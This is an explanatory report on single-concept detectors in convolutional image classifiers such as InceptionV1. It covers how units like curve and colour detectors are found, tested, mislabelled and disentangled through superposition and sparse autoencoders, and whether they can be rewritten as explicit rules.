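# Single-concept detectors in image classifiers, and whether they can be rewritten as explicit rules without losing accuracy

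## What a single-concept detector is and what it means to recode one

A single-concept detector is a part of a trained image classifier that responds to one nameable thing in a picture, such as a curve at a certain angle, a patch of colour or a wheel, and to little else. An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label from a fixed list. The best-studied detectors are in convolutional neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions. Training starts with random numerical settings, called weights, and adjusts them gradually until the network gets most labels right. This process depends only on the final label. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that units that respond to curves form anyway, although curves are many steps of abstraction away from any label.

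Recoding a detector means rewriting its learned computation explicitly, as weights that a person chose for a stated reason, a fixed formula, or a logical rule. Researchers have done three different things that fit this definition, and whether the classifier stays as accurate depends heavily on what they rewrote. Telling the three apart requires some knowledge of what a layer of the classifier computes.

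### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer holds a set of small weight patterns, called kernels. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes how each kernel slides across the grids. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the number underneath it and adds up the products. Each kernel's sums form one new grid, the activation map, which shows where in the image the pattern occurred and how strongly. Researchers call this output channel a neuron, a channel, a filter or a kernel; "unit" covers all of them.

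Suppose a 3×3 kernel has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Multiplying each weight by the pixel under it and adding the products gives 0 over an evenly lit patch, 3 over a patch that is dark on the left (0) and bright on the right (1), and −3 over the mirror image of that patch. This kernel is a crude detector for vertical edges with the dark side on the left. The layer uses the same nine weights at every position, so an edge gives the same sum in the corner of the photograph as in the centre.

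The size of the map follows from counting the places where the kernel fits. A 3×3 kernel has four possible places on a 4×4 grid, so the map is 2×2. In general, for an input of width *i*, a kernel of width *k*, a border of *p* zeros on each side and steps of length *s*, Dumoulin and Visin give the output width as

o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Each layer after the first takes all the activation maps of the previous layer as input. Each kernel has a separate small grid of weights for each incoming map, and the layer adds up the results. The connection between an earlier unit and a later one is therefore a grid of perhaps 5×5 numbers, which shows at which relative positions the earlier unit raises or lowers the later one's activation. People can sometimes interpret these grids by viewing them as pictures, and most of the work on detectors depends on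 this.

The sum then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is a function rather than a unit in the sense above. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). In the edge example, the outputs 3, 0 and −3 become 3, 0 and 0, so the detector does not respond to the reversed edge. Detecting that edge requires a second kernel with the signs flipped. Without a nonlinear function such as ReLU between them, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixels. The ReLU also makes detectors output zero most of the time. One curve unit that Cammarata and colleagues examined averages about −200 before the ReLU and gives a non-zero output in only 11% of cases.

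The network also pools between some layers, usually by keeping only the largest value in each small window of a map. This shrinks the map and makes the exact position of a pattern matter a little less.

### InceptionV1 and ImageNet

Most of the detectors that researchers have analysed in detail come from one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) built it for a public image-recognition contest that year, where it set a new state of the art, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions*. The network takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and has 22 layers with weights. The first layer uses 7×7 kernels in steps of two pixels, with a border of three zeros. For these values, the formula above gives maps 112 positions wide, which matches the published design. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each label.

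Most of the layers in between are "Inception modules". A module runs kernels of size 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 side by side, together with a pooling branch, and stacks the resulting maps. For instance, the layer that later work calls mixed3b joins 128, 192, 96 and 64 units from its four branches into 480, each with a map of 28×28 positions. That layer therefore produces 376,320 numbers for each photograph. The whole network has around 10,000 units, according to Distill, the online journal that published much of the research on them. A group of people can go through that many one by one, which is a large part of why researchers study a network from 2014.

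InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that its makers gathered through image search engines and paid online workers to check. The full database held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings in August 2014, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. However, when practitioners say a model was "trained on ImageNet", they typically mean the classification data from the 2012 contest, according to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). That subset has 1,000 classes and gives each image one correct label. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

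The choice of classes affects which detectors a network learns. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes (*Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives 118), with separate classes for Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. To distinguish such similar breeds, a network needs many units for snouts, ears and fur, and InceptionV1 has them. A manual check of 1,500 test images found 5 labeling errors.

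### From edges to a car

The first layer of a network trained on photographs mostly learns Gabor filters, which are small patches of angled light and dark stripes that fade towards the rim and respond to edges. Later layers combine these filters. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each tuned to a different orientation. These units take their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The 5×5 grid of weights between an early curve unit and a later one of the same orientation has large positive weights along a curve and small negative or zero weights around it, so the later unit responds to short pieces of curve that line up along a longer one. Early curve units of the opposite orientation reduce its activation. The next layers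 use the curve units to build detectors for circles, spirals and rounded solid shapes.

The essay's vocabulary has become standard. A *feature* is a single number computed from the image. In practice it is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, which Olah and colleagues call a direction. The simplest direction is a single unit. A *circuit* is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, the early curve units, the later curve unit and the grids of weights between them form a small circuit. A single-concept detector, as this report uses the term, is close to what Olah and colleagues call a pure feature, which responds to a single underlying property. Many units are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

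Their car example shows what a composed detector looks like in a later layer. One of the 512 units in mixed4c, a layer in the middle of the network, responds to cars. Its inputs include features from earlier layers that respond to windows and to wheels. Windows excite the car unit in the upper part of the area its kernel covers, and wheels excite it in the lower part. The circuit amounts to a short description of a car seen from the side, with windows above wheels.

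A toy version shows how sums and a ReLU can produce something like a logical "and". Let *w* be the evidence for windows in the upper half and *v* the evidence for wheels in the lower half, each between 0 and 1, and let the unit compute ReLU(w + v − 1). The output is 0 for a house front, which has windows but no wheels, and for a bicycle, which has wheels but no windows. When both features are fully present, the output is 1. An overturned car gets a low output because its parts are in the wrong halves. The real unit has many more inputs and no clean cut-off.

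That last difference makes recoding difficult. "Windows above wheels" is three words long, while the learned unit is a large set of numerical weights. Some of the weights clearly correspond to the phrase. The rest may be noise left over from training, or they may affect the output in ways nobody has noticed. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the smaller weights have no known role even in the curve units, which they understand best. A rewrite keeps the part that somebody understood and drops or replaces the rest, and measuring accuracy afterwards is a way to find out whether the rest mattered.

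### Three meanings of recoding

The most literal way to recode a detector is to set its weights by hand. A researcher studies the circuit, works out the method it implements, sets aside the learned weights and writes new ones that follow the same method. Olah and colleagues list this among their tests of whether they have understood the curve units, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did it in *Curve Circuits* by building a small network from scratch whose units respond to curves. This makes the path from the pixels to one family of detectors explicit. The path is still a neural network with kernels and ReLUs, but the researcher has chosen each weight for a reason. The researcher can then put the new units into InceptionV1, leaving everything outside the path as trained, or keep them separate and show the same drawn curves to both sets of units.

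A second group of researchers replaces the early filters with fixed formulas. The formula for a Gabor filter computes every weight in the kernel from a few settings, including the filter's angle, size and stripe spacing. VOneNets, a family of networks described in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), begin with a bank of these filters. Their designers drew the settings at random from measurements of the visual cortex rather than from a trained network. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform*, Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko (2017) instead begin with a scattering network, which is a cascade of predefined filters derived from the mathematics of wavelets (short, localised waves). A follow-up paper, *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (2018), presents the same approach as a step towards more interpretable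 networks.

In both designs, the front end is an explicit formula and the layers behind it are learned. Those layers train on top of the formula from the start and contain all the detectors for wheels, snouts and cars. This is "rewriting" in a looser sense, because the formula does the job of a whole layer and nobody translates a particular learned unit. The idea is older than InceptionV1. Szegedy and colleagues mention an earlier vision model with fixed Gabor filters and contrast it with their own network, which learns all its filters.

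The third approach turns the network's decision into if-then rules but leaves the detectors neural. ERIC, a method by Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), cuts a trained network at a chosen layer and reduces each unit there to a yes or a no, with yes meaning that the unit's total activity over the whole map exceeds its average on the training images. An algorithm that grows decision trees then fits rules over these values to the original network's behaviour, so no person has to write them. The rules replace the later layers, and a rule may also require that a unit be off. Townsend and colleagues illustrate this general style of explanation with an example from another group's work, in which wing and beak together imply bird. People can read how such rules get from parts to a label, but the rules don't explain how the network recognises a wing.

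Someone recoding the car unit by hand would write a new grid of weights, with positive numbers for windows at the top and for wheels at the bottom. A fixed front end would supply the edges from which windows and wheels are eventually built, but leave the car unit itself to training. A rule extractor would keep the window and wheel units as they are and write "if windows and wheels, then car". ERIC bases each unit's yes or no on the total over its map, so a rule built on the window and wheel units can't take into account which of the two is on top.

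### Accuracy of what, compared with what

"Without losing accuracy" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity stayed the same. It could be the response of a single detector, compared when a hand-built curve unit and a learned one are given the same drawings, or the share of test images that the whole network labels correctly. A copy can easily preserve one but not the other. It may match most of the original's responses but miss faint ones that later layers rely on, which can lower the network's accuracy, or it may differ from the original in ways that never change a label.

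The standard of comparison also varies. A hand-written detector or a rule set can be compared with the network it came from. For a rule set, this can mean measuring how often it agrees with the correct labels or how often it agrees with the original network's answers, including the mistakes. The second measure is called fidelity. A network with a formula in front has no original, so its designers compare it with other networks that learned all their layers. The task matters too. Oyallon and colleagues work on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, while Townsend and colleagues test ERIC on photographs of roads, with three types of scene at a time, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

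Whether the later layers were retrained probably affects the meaning of an accuracy figure more than anything else. Later layers trained behind a fixed front end can adapt to whatever its formula outputs. If such a network does well, early filters do not need to be learned, as Oyallon and colleagues claim, but this does not show that the formula reproduces what a learned layer would have computed. Putting a hand-written detector into a frozen network is a much stricter test of whether it captures the original unit, because the layers above still have weights that training tuned to that unit's exact output.

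Even the harsh test can make a poor copy look good. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 units, and switching off a handful may barely change its labels. If so, a replacement that outputs only zeros would also seem to preserve accuracy. An accuracy figure for a network with a hand-written detector should therefore appear next to the figure for the same network with the detector removed and not replaced.

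## Finding a detector and testing that it responds to one concept

Researchers usually find a single-concept detector by using quick methods to give each unit a provisional label, then running slower experiments to test that label. The experiments can take much longer than planned. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve units of InceptionV1 in a week but spent months on them. Testing matters for recoding because researchers base the hand-written version on what they believe the unit computes, so if the label is wrong, that version will compute something else.

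### Finding candidates

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate a unit most. Each activation depends only on a limited window of the image, called the unit's receptive field, so researchers crop the photographs to that window. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) reports that in VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers, the window grows from 7×7 pixels in the first layer to 139×139 in the fifth. If the top crops all show the same thing, the unit has a candidate label. But things occur together in photographs, so a unit whose top crops all show boats on water may respond to either the boats or the water.

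Feature visualisation avoids this problem by generating an image instead of searching for one. A program starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article on another family of units in InceptionV1, treats the result as causal evidence, because the noise was changed only in ways that made the unit fire more strongly. To check for a second, unrelated stimulus, researchers can generate several images at once and reward differences between them. Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve units and still got only curves.

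A person still has to look at these pictures and name what they show. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the naming with a labelled dataset called Broden. It marks, mostly pixel by pixel, where an image contains any of 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, along with scenes, textures, materials and 11 colours. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. It then enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, marks the region above that level, and compares this region with the region for each concept. The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

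IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

The method adds up both counts over the whole dataset before dividing. Suppose the dataset has three photographs and the concept is "wheel". In the first, the unit's region covers 20 pixels and the wheel covers 30, with 15 in common, so 35 pixels lie in at least one region. In the second, the unit's region covers 10 pixels but there is no wheel. In the third, a wheel covers 20 pixels but the unit stays below its threshold. The second and third photographs add to the total area but not to the overlap, so firing without a wheel and missing a wheel both lower the score. Across all three photographs, the regions share 15 pixels and together cover 35 + 10 + 20 = 65, so the IoU is 15/65, or about 0.23.

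Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04. That cutoff is low, but the 0.5% threshold also limits how high a score can be. The unit's regions make up only about 0.5% of the dataset, so even a perfect detector for a concept that covers 5% of all pixels could score at most about 0.1. For a colour of average share, the limit is about 0.055, because the 11 colour names together cover every pixel, an average of 9% each.

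To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 highlighted patches for each unit of AlexNet, an older classifier, and asked whether the label described most of them. They counted only units for which people had already agreed on a description. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

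Broden's vocabulary explains much of the shortfall in early layers. It has no entry for a curve at a given angle, and it drops position words such as "left". Olah's group compared their own labels for mixed3b with those of Network Dissection. Network Dissection gave object labels, with weak scores, to many units that looked to the group like curve or boundary detectors. For one unit, the best match was "cat", although the unit seems to respond to whiskers pointing left.

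*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes the broader criticism that even in the type of network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units scores above 4% for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit for that concept. Finding that out requires removing the unit and measuring what the network loses.

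Still, an experiment by Bau and colleagues suggests that single units are a sensible place to look for detectors. When they replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random weighted mixtures of the same units, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the mixing exactly, so the mixed network would give the same answers as the original. The alignment between concepts and units therefore comes from how the network was trained, and it could disappear without changing accuracy.

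### Testing the curve unit 3b:379

Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for a detector: top images, feature visualisation, drawn images, rotated images, the unit's inputs, its uses in later layers, and a hand-written copy of its circuit. Cammarata and colleagues used most of these to study unit 379 in mixed3b (3b:379), and added a large labelling exercise.

The curve unit mentioned earlier fires in only about 11% of cases. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so someone who saw only those images might call it a clock detector. Drawn images can rule this out because they contain only what the researcher put there. Cammarata and colleagues drew simple curves and varied their orientation and curvature. The best drawings activated the curve units up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on photographs. Changing a curve's colour or filling it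 in made little difference.

They also drew angles to test whether any shape with the right orientation would activate the unit. An angle activated it somewhat when one arm lay along the direction of the unit's curve, and more when both arms fitted the curve as closely as possible. Activation rose gradually as the researchers rounded off the corner. Straight edges partially activated the unit within a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if a straight edge is treated as a curve with an infinite radius.

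Cammarata and colleagues conclude from the same drawings that curve detectors are fragile. They plotted the activation as a heat map, with orientation on one axis and curvature on the other. The bright area is roughly a triangle, because a tightly bent curve contains more orientations than a nearly straight one. Thin streaks, which they call wisps, run through it. Two drawings on either side of a streak can look almost identical to a person, yet their activations can differ by several standard deviations. They found the same problem in edge detectors as early as the second layer. They varied only two properties, and they suspect that changing pixels freely would reveal worse cases. Because of the streaks, the description "a curve at this angle" leaves out part of what the unit does, and a hand-written detector could easily leave it out too.

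In the rotation test, the researchers gradually turned photographs that excited one curve unit. The unit's activation fell along a bell-shaped curve, and the unit for the next orientation began to fire. A clock detector should still respond to a clock turned 45 degrees, so this result also counts against the clock hypothesis. Together, the ten curve units in mixed3b cover nearly the full circle, and units that respond to two orientations help fill the gaps at a few angles.

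These tests used images that suited the hypothesis. To find out what else makes the unit fire, the team drew a fixed number of images from each band of activation, from strongly negative (before the ReLU) to strongly positive. Nick Cammarata then sorted the images, more than 800 in all, by hand without seeing their activations. His groups were curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves more than 45 degrees away from the unit's orientation. The groups separated well by activation. Strong activations went with clear curves, weak ones with curves that were too flat or slightly turned, and the most negative values with curves facing the wrong way.

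Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. Cammarata and colleagues left out a precision-recall curve because strong activations are extremely rare, which makes recall depend almost entirely on labelling errors. Suppose that, out of a million image patches, 1,000 show clear curves and the unit fires strongly for all of them. If the labeller mistakes 1% of the other 999,000 for curves, the unit appears to have missed 9,990 curves. Its measured recall is then 1,000/10,990, or about 9%, although its true recall is 100%.

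Cammarata and colleagues used contribution to expected activation instead, which multiplies each activation level by how often it occurs. If a unit fires at level 1 on 90 patches and at level 20 on 10 patches, the ten strong activations contribute 200 of the total 290. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. They attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activate the unit.

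They had some evidence for this from the unit's inputs. Before the ReLU, each activation in the previous layer, mixed3a, adds exactly its value times its weight to the unit's total. The researchers used feature visualisation to turn these contributions into pictures, and many images labelled "unrelated" turned out to contain faint curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata had also started to see afterimages and could no longer be sure about subtle ones. The explanation is plausible, but it depends on these pictures and on one labeller, who was testing his own hypothesis.

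The unit's inputs and uses, described in the previous section, also fit the label. A hand-written copy of the circuit produces similar responses. Olah and colleagues accept that none of this evidence rules out a rare second stimulus. The evidence does show that any second stimulus must be rare or have a weak effect.

### High-low frequency detectors

Researchers might have found curve detectors because they were looking for them, since curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, but nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond when one side of their window contains fine texture and the other side is smooth or blurred. Their top images include the metal lattice of a microphone and the head feathers of a hummingbird, which are often in focus against a blurred background. The units also respond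 to changes in texture where no object ends, so they are not simply detecting object boundaries.

The researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They varied the angle of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units in the family covered all 360 degrees, as the curve units do.

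The weights show how these units work. Their strongest inputs from the previous layer fall into two groups, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. All the detectors in the family use the same two groups and differ in how they arrange them. Let F stand for fine texture and C for coarse texture, each between 0 and 1 on either side of the window. A simplified detector is then

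ReLU(F_left − F_right + C_right − C_left)

The output is 2 when the left side is fine and the right side is coarse. It is 0 when both sides are alike or when the left is coarse and the right is fine. The real weights mostly follow this symmetry, with some exceptions. For example, one input unit already responds to a contrast between textures, but the detector seems to use it only as a sign of fine texture.

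In the next layer, these detectors mainly help to find the edges of objects. Of the 20 units in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries, and those eight often respond in the same way whichever side has the finer texture. Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, in each case about 29% to 33% of the way through the layers. Network Dissection could not have named this family, since none of Broden's categories covers a contrast between two textures.

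### Colour units

The curve units respond similarly whatever the colour. Other units depend on colour in different ways. Olah's group sorted all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. Most units in the first layer are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond where a colour meets its near-opposite, such as blue next to yellow.

From mixed3a onwards, many units instead compare a colour with the absence of colour. The clearest case is a "black and white" detector, whose large weights are almost all negative and come from units that respond to colours, so it fires when none of those units does. A version with two colour inputs would be ReLU(1 − c₁ − c₂), which gives 1 for a grey patch and 0 when either colour is fully present, like the logical rule "not (colour 1 or colour 2)". Such a unit can identify greyscale photographs, which may be useful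 because some ImageNet classes probably contain more of them than others. The evidence for what each unit detects varies a lot, since the group studied some units for months and many others for a few minutes.

A number would make it easier to compare units. Rafegas and Vanrell (2016), in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks*, proposed an index of colour selectivity and found that it falls from early layers to deeper ones. Rafegas and colleagues later calculated such an index from each unit's top images. They take up to 100 crops that excite the unit most and average them, giving more weight to the stronger ones. If the crops share a red spot, so does the average, and if their colours differ, the average turns greyish. They then find the direction *v* in which the colours of the averaged image vary most, and measure its angle to the axis *b* that runs from black to white:

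α = (1/90°) · arccos( b·v / (|b| |v|) )

If the average image contains only shades of grey, *v* lies along *b* and the index is 0. If it varies between red and green at constant brightness, the angle is 90 degrees and the index is 1. If its colour and brightness change together by equal amounts, the angle is 45 degrees and the index is 0.5.

In VGG-M, 40% of the units in the first layer were colour-selective by this measure, compared with 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. On a subset of ImageNet, the network's top prediction was wrong for 27.5% of colour images and for 51.1% of the same images in grey. The network therefore relies on colour, but this doesn't show that the task requires it, because the network was trained on colour photographs and one trained on grey photographs might do better on the grey images.

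A high index also doesn't prove that a unit detects only colour. Ladybirds are red, so a ladybird detector would have a reddish average image. Rafegas and colleagues also calculate a class index, which helps to tell colour detectors from object detectors. If the top N images come from M classes, the index is (N − M)/(N − 1). It is 1 if all the images belong to one class and 0 if each belongs to a different one. The fifth layer does contain a unit highly selective for ladybirds, and the fourth has one for red mushrooms.

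The class index can also be misleading. One unit in the second layer scores highly for digital clocks, but its window is only 27×27 pixels, so it probably responds to some small pattern that digital clocks share.

Altered images are a better way to separate colour from shape. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) measured how units responded to ImageNet photographs and to synthetic versions of them. Units responded to opposed pairs of colours in the earliest stage and to a wide range of single hues after the first layer. In deeper layers, colour and shape were strongly entangled, and units responded to coloured parts of objects or to an object and its surroundings. Colour detectors in the strict sense are therefore easiest to find early in the network. Even there, the families of detectors overlap somewhat. For example, the fine-texture inputs of the high-low frequency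 detectors respond slightly to bright green and magenta.

### When a label is wrong

The top photographs for 3b:379 wrongly suggested a clock detector, and testing with drawings revealed the mistake. For unit 406 in mixed4a (4a:406), it was the drawings that were misleading. When Cammarata and colleagues tested it with drawn curves, it looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, with confusing extra responses at two other angles. But the photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans, seen at an angle so that the rim is a circle tilted in space. The researchers now think of the unit as a tilted-circle detector. Recoding it as a curve detector would reproduce part of its behaviour but miss its function. The researchers admit that deciding whether a unit detects a shape or an object is partly a matter of judgement in this layer, where the network shifts from detecting shapes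 to detecting objects.

Feature visualisation has come under heavier criticism than top images or drawings. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation. The circuit passes on the original unit's response to photographs, but substitutes another unit's response to artificial images, so visualising a feather unit can produce a picture of a doughnut. When they did this to the entire last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

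Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unmodified InceptionV1, which is more relevant here because few researchers expect sabotage in the networks they study. They visualised the units in its last layer, each of which stands for a known class, and compared how the earlier layers responded to these visualisations and to photographs of the same class. Through about the first two-thirds of the network, the response to a visualisation of "cat" was no more similar to the response to cat photographs than the response to unrelated photographs was. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualisations therefore activate the right unit in the last layer, but mostly through different processing in the earlier layers than photographs do.

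Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for caution. A visualisation shows an image that maximises a unit's activation, but we can infer little from it about how the unit responds to other images. The unit might respond strongly to everything that resembles the picture, or to almost nothing except the picture itself. They prove that, without further knowledge of the network, the images with the highest and lowest activation aren't enough to guarantee a correct prediction of the unit's activation for a new image, or even of whether it will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

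This is a serious objection to labels that rely on feature visualisation alone. It weakens the case for 3b:379 less, because the tests with drawn curves and hand-labelled photographs measure the unit's response directly, and the labels cover the whole range of activations, including weak ones. Reading the weights would also help detect sabotage, because the added circuit needs connections that a normal curve detector lacks. The pictures of the unit's inputs are weaker evidence because they are also feature visualisations. The experiment on the unmodified network tested units in the last layer, so it doesn't show how well the method works for a curve unit only a few layers from the pixels.

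Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and other methods to confirm what the visualisations suggest. They advise combining visualisations with photographs, but point out that someone can also manipulate the photographs that activate a unit most.

### Automated labels since 2025

A method that takes months to study ten units is impractical for a whole network, so researchers have kept looking for ways to automate the labeling. Methods developed after Network Dissection removed the need for pixel-by-pixel annotation. CLIP-Dissect (2023), for instance, matches a unit's top images with a list of possible labels, using a model that scores how well a text fits an image. More recent methods use language models to write the label.

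Most studies with human raters tested a unit's label by asking whether it fits the images that activate the unit most strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this ignores the unit's weaker activations and any images that fit the label but don't activate the unit. They propose measuring the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept across all images. Judging every image would cost about $600 per label, so they developed a way to pick the most informative images and combine several raters' answers. This cut the estimated cost of their whole comparison from $108,000 to $720.

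They also found that paid raters get a simple concept wrong about 13% of the time. For a rare concept, that error rate produces more false sightings than real ones, which is the problem Cammarata and colleagues had with recall. The best labels in their comparison came from Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat" and did better than newer methods that use language models.

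One response to the problem with top images is to add contrasting images. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a vision-language model is given nine top images of a unit and nine contrasting ones, and generates three candidate labels. The researchers score labels by AUC, the probability that a random image of the concept activates the unit more than a random other image, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding these candidates to CLIP-Dissect raised its average score in one test from 0.83 to 0.88. Candidates based on the top images alone raised it to 0.86, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the benefit of the contrasting images is uncertain.

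*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model's guesses about what a unit detects. The language model suggests a concept, an image generator produces five pictures of it, and the program records how strongly they activate the unit on average. The language model then receives the scores so far and suggests another concept. After ten rounds, it proposes a more general label. For one unit, the list began with ImageNet labels such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting". On average, a quarter of the final labels were not in the initial vocabulary.

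LINE reached an average AUC of 0.95 on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, but the benchmark also uses generated pictures to test labels. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore used real photographs to measure the correlation between a unit's activations and how well each photograph fitted the unit's label. LINE came first again, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, against 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. A model rather than a person judged the fit, which may have lowered the correlations. Even so, correlations this low leave most of what the units do unexplained. The main comparison also leaves out Linear Explanations.

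In a more direct test, Zaigrajew and colleagues edited only the labelled object out of a photograph. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation to nearly zero, although the editing sometimes failed or left traces that could affect the result. They focus on deep layers, where units respond to things that are easy to name. The image generator sometimes fails to produce a suitable picture of an abstract concept, and this may well happen with a curve at a precise angle. The search can also find only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts and miss the others.

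## Separating concepts that share a unit

Many units can't be rewritten as rules as they stand because they respond to more than one concept. Olah and colleagues describe unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 (4e:55), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting some subtle property they share.

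A unit can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a unit for dog heads seen from any side. Earlier layers detect left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, and the later unit responds to either. "Left-facing dog head or right-facing dog head" is a sensible rule because both halves are evidence for a dog. A polysemantic unit could also be written as a rule, such as "cat face or car front or cat leg", but a later unit that used this as evidence for a cat would also respond to cars.

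The connections between units are even harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weights between them represent 5 × 5 = 25 links between concepts. Nobody can examine these links separately, because they share the same weights. One link may be useful to the network while the other 24 are side effects, but a person rewriting the weights can't keep the useful link without the rest.

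### Superposition

The car detector in mixed4c suggests how a unit comes to respond to more than one concept. This detector responds to cars and little else, but the next layer has no equivalent. Olah and colleagues found that the network instead spreads the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. They call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features than it has units.

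An invented layer with two units, A and B, shows how three features can fit into two numbers. Suppose a dog produces the activations (1, 0), a cat (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). Unit A then responds to dogs and cars, and unit B to cats and cars, so both are polysemantic and neither detects only cars. Units in the next layer can still tell the three apart:

dog = ReLU(A − B)

cat = ReLU(B − A)

car = ReLU(A + B − 1)

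For a car, these formulas give 0, 0 and 1, and for a dog they give 1, 0 and 0. The scheme fails when a dog and a cat appear together, because their activations add up to (1, 1) and the next layer detects a car. It also misses a faint car with activations (0.5, 0.5), for which all three formulas give 0. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, such as dogs and cars.

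Larger layers have room for more features with little overlap. A layer with *n* units can have at most *n* directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Two directions 85 degrees apart overlap by cos 85°, or about 0.09, so measuring one feature picks up only about 9% of the other.

If this explanation is right, the thing to recode is often a direction across several units, and researchers first have to find it.

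### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for such directions. Researchers train it on the activations of one layer and leave the classifier unchanged. Let *x* be the list of activations at one image position, which has 480 numbers in mixed3b. In the standard design, an encoder converts *x* into a longer list of feature activations *f*:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

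Each row of *W* holds one weight per unit, so every feature is a weighted sum of the units with a threshold. The numbers in *b* and *c* are learned offsets. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *dᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, a list of how much the feature adds to each unit. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the loss

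‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with the total activity of the features, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions.

Suppose the decoder for the two-unit layer has directions of length 1 for dog (1, 0), cat (0, 1) and car (0.71, 0.71). It can rebuild the activations (1, 1) exactly as 1 × dog + 1 × cat, or as 1.41 × car. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the dog and cat but only 0.14 for the car, so training favours the car. The penalty also makes the car activation slightly too weak. The loss is lowest at 1.36 × car, which gives (0.96, 0.96) instead of (1, 1).

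The autoencoder would produce the same output for a photograph that actually showed a dog next to a cat. It is trained to use few active features, which assumes something about how the network stores information, and the features it finds depend on that assumption.

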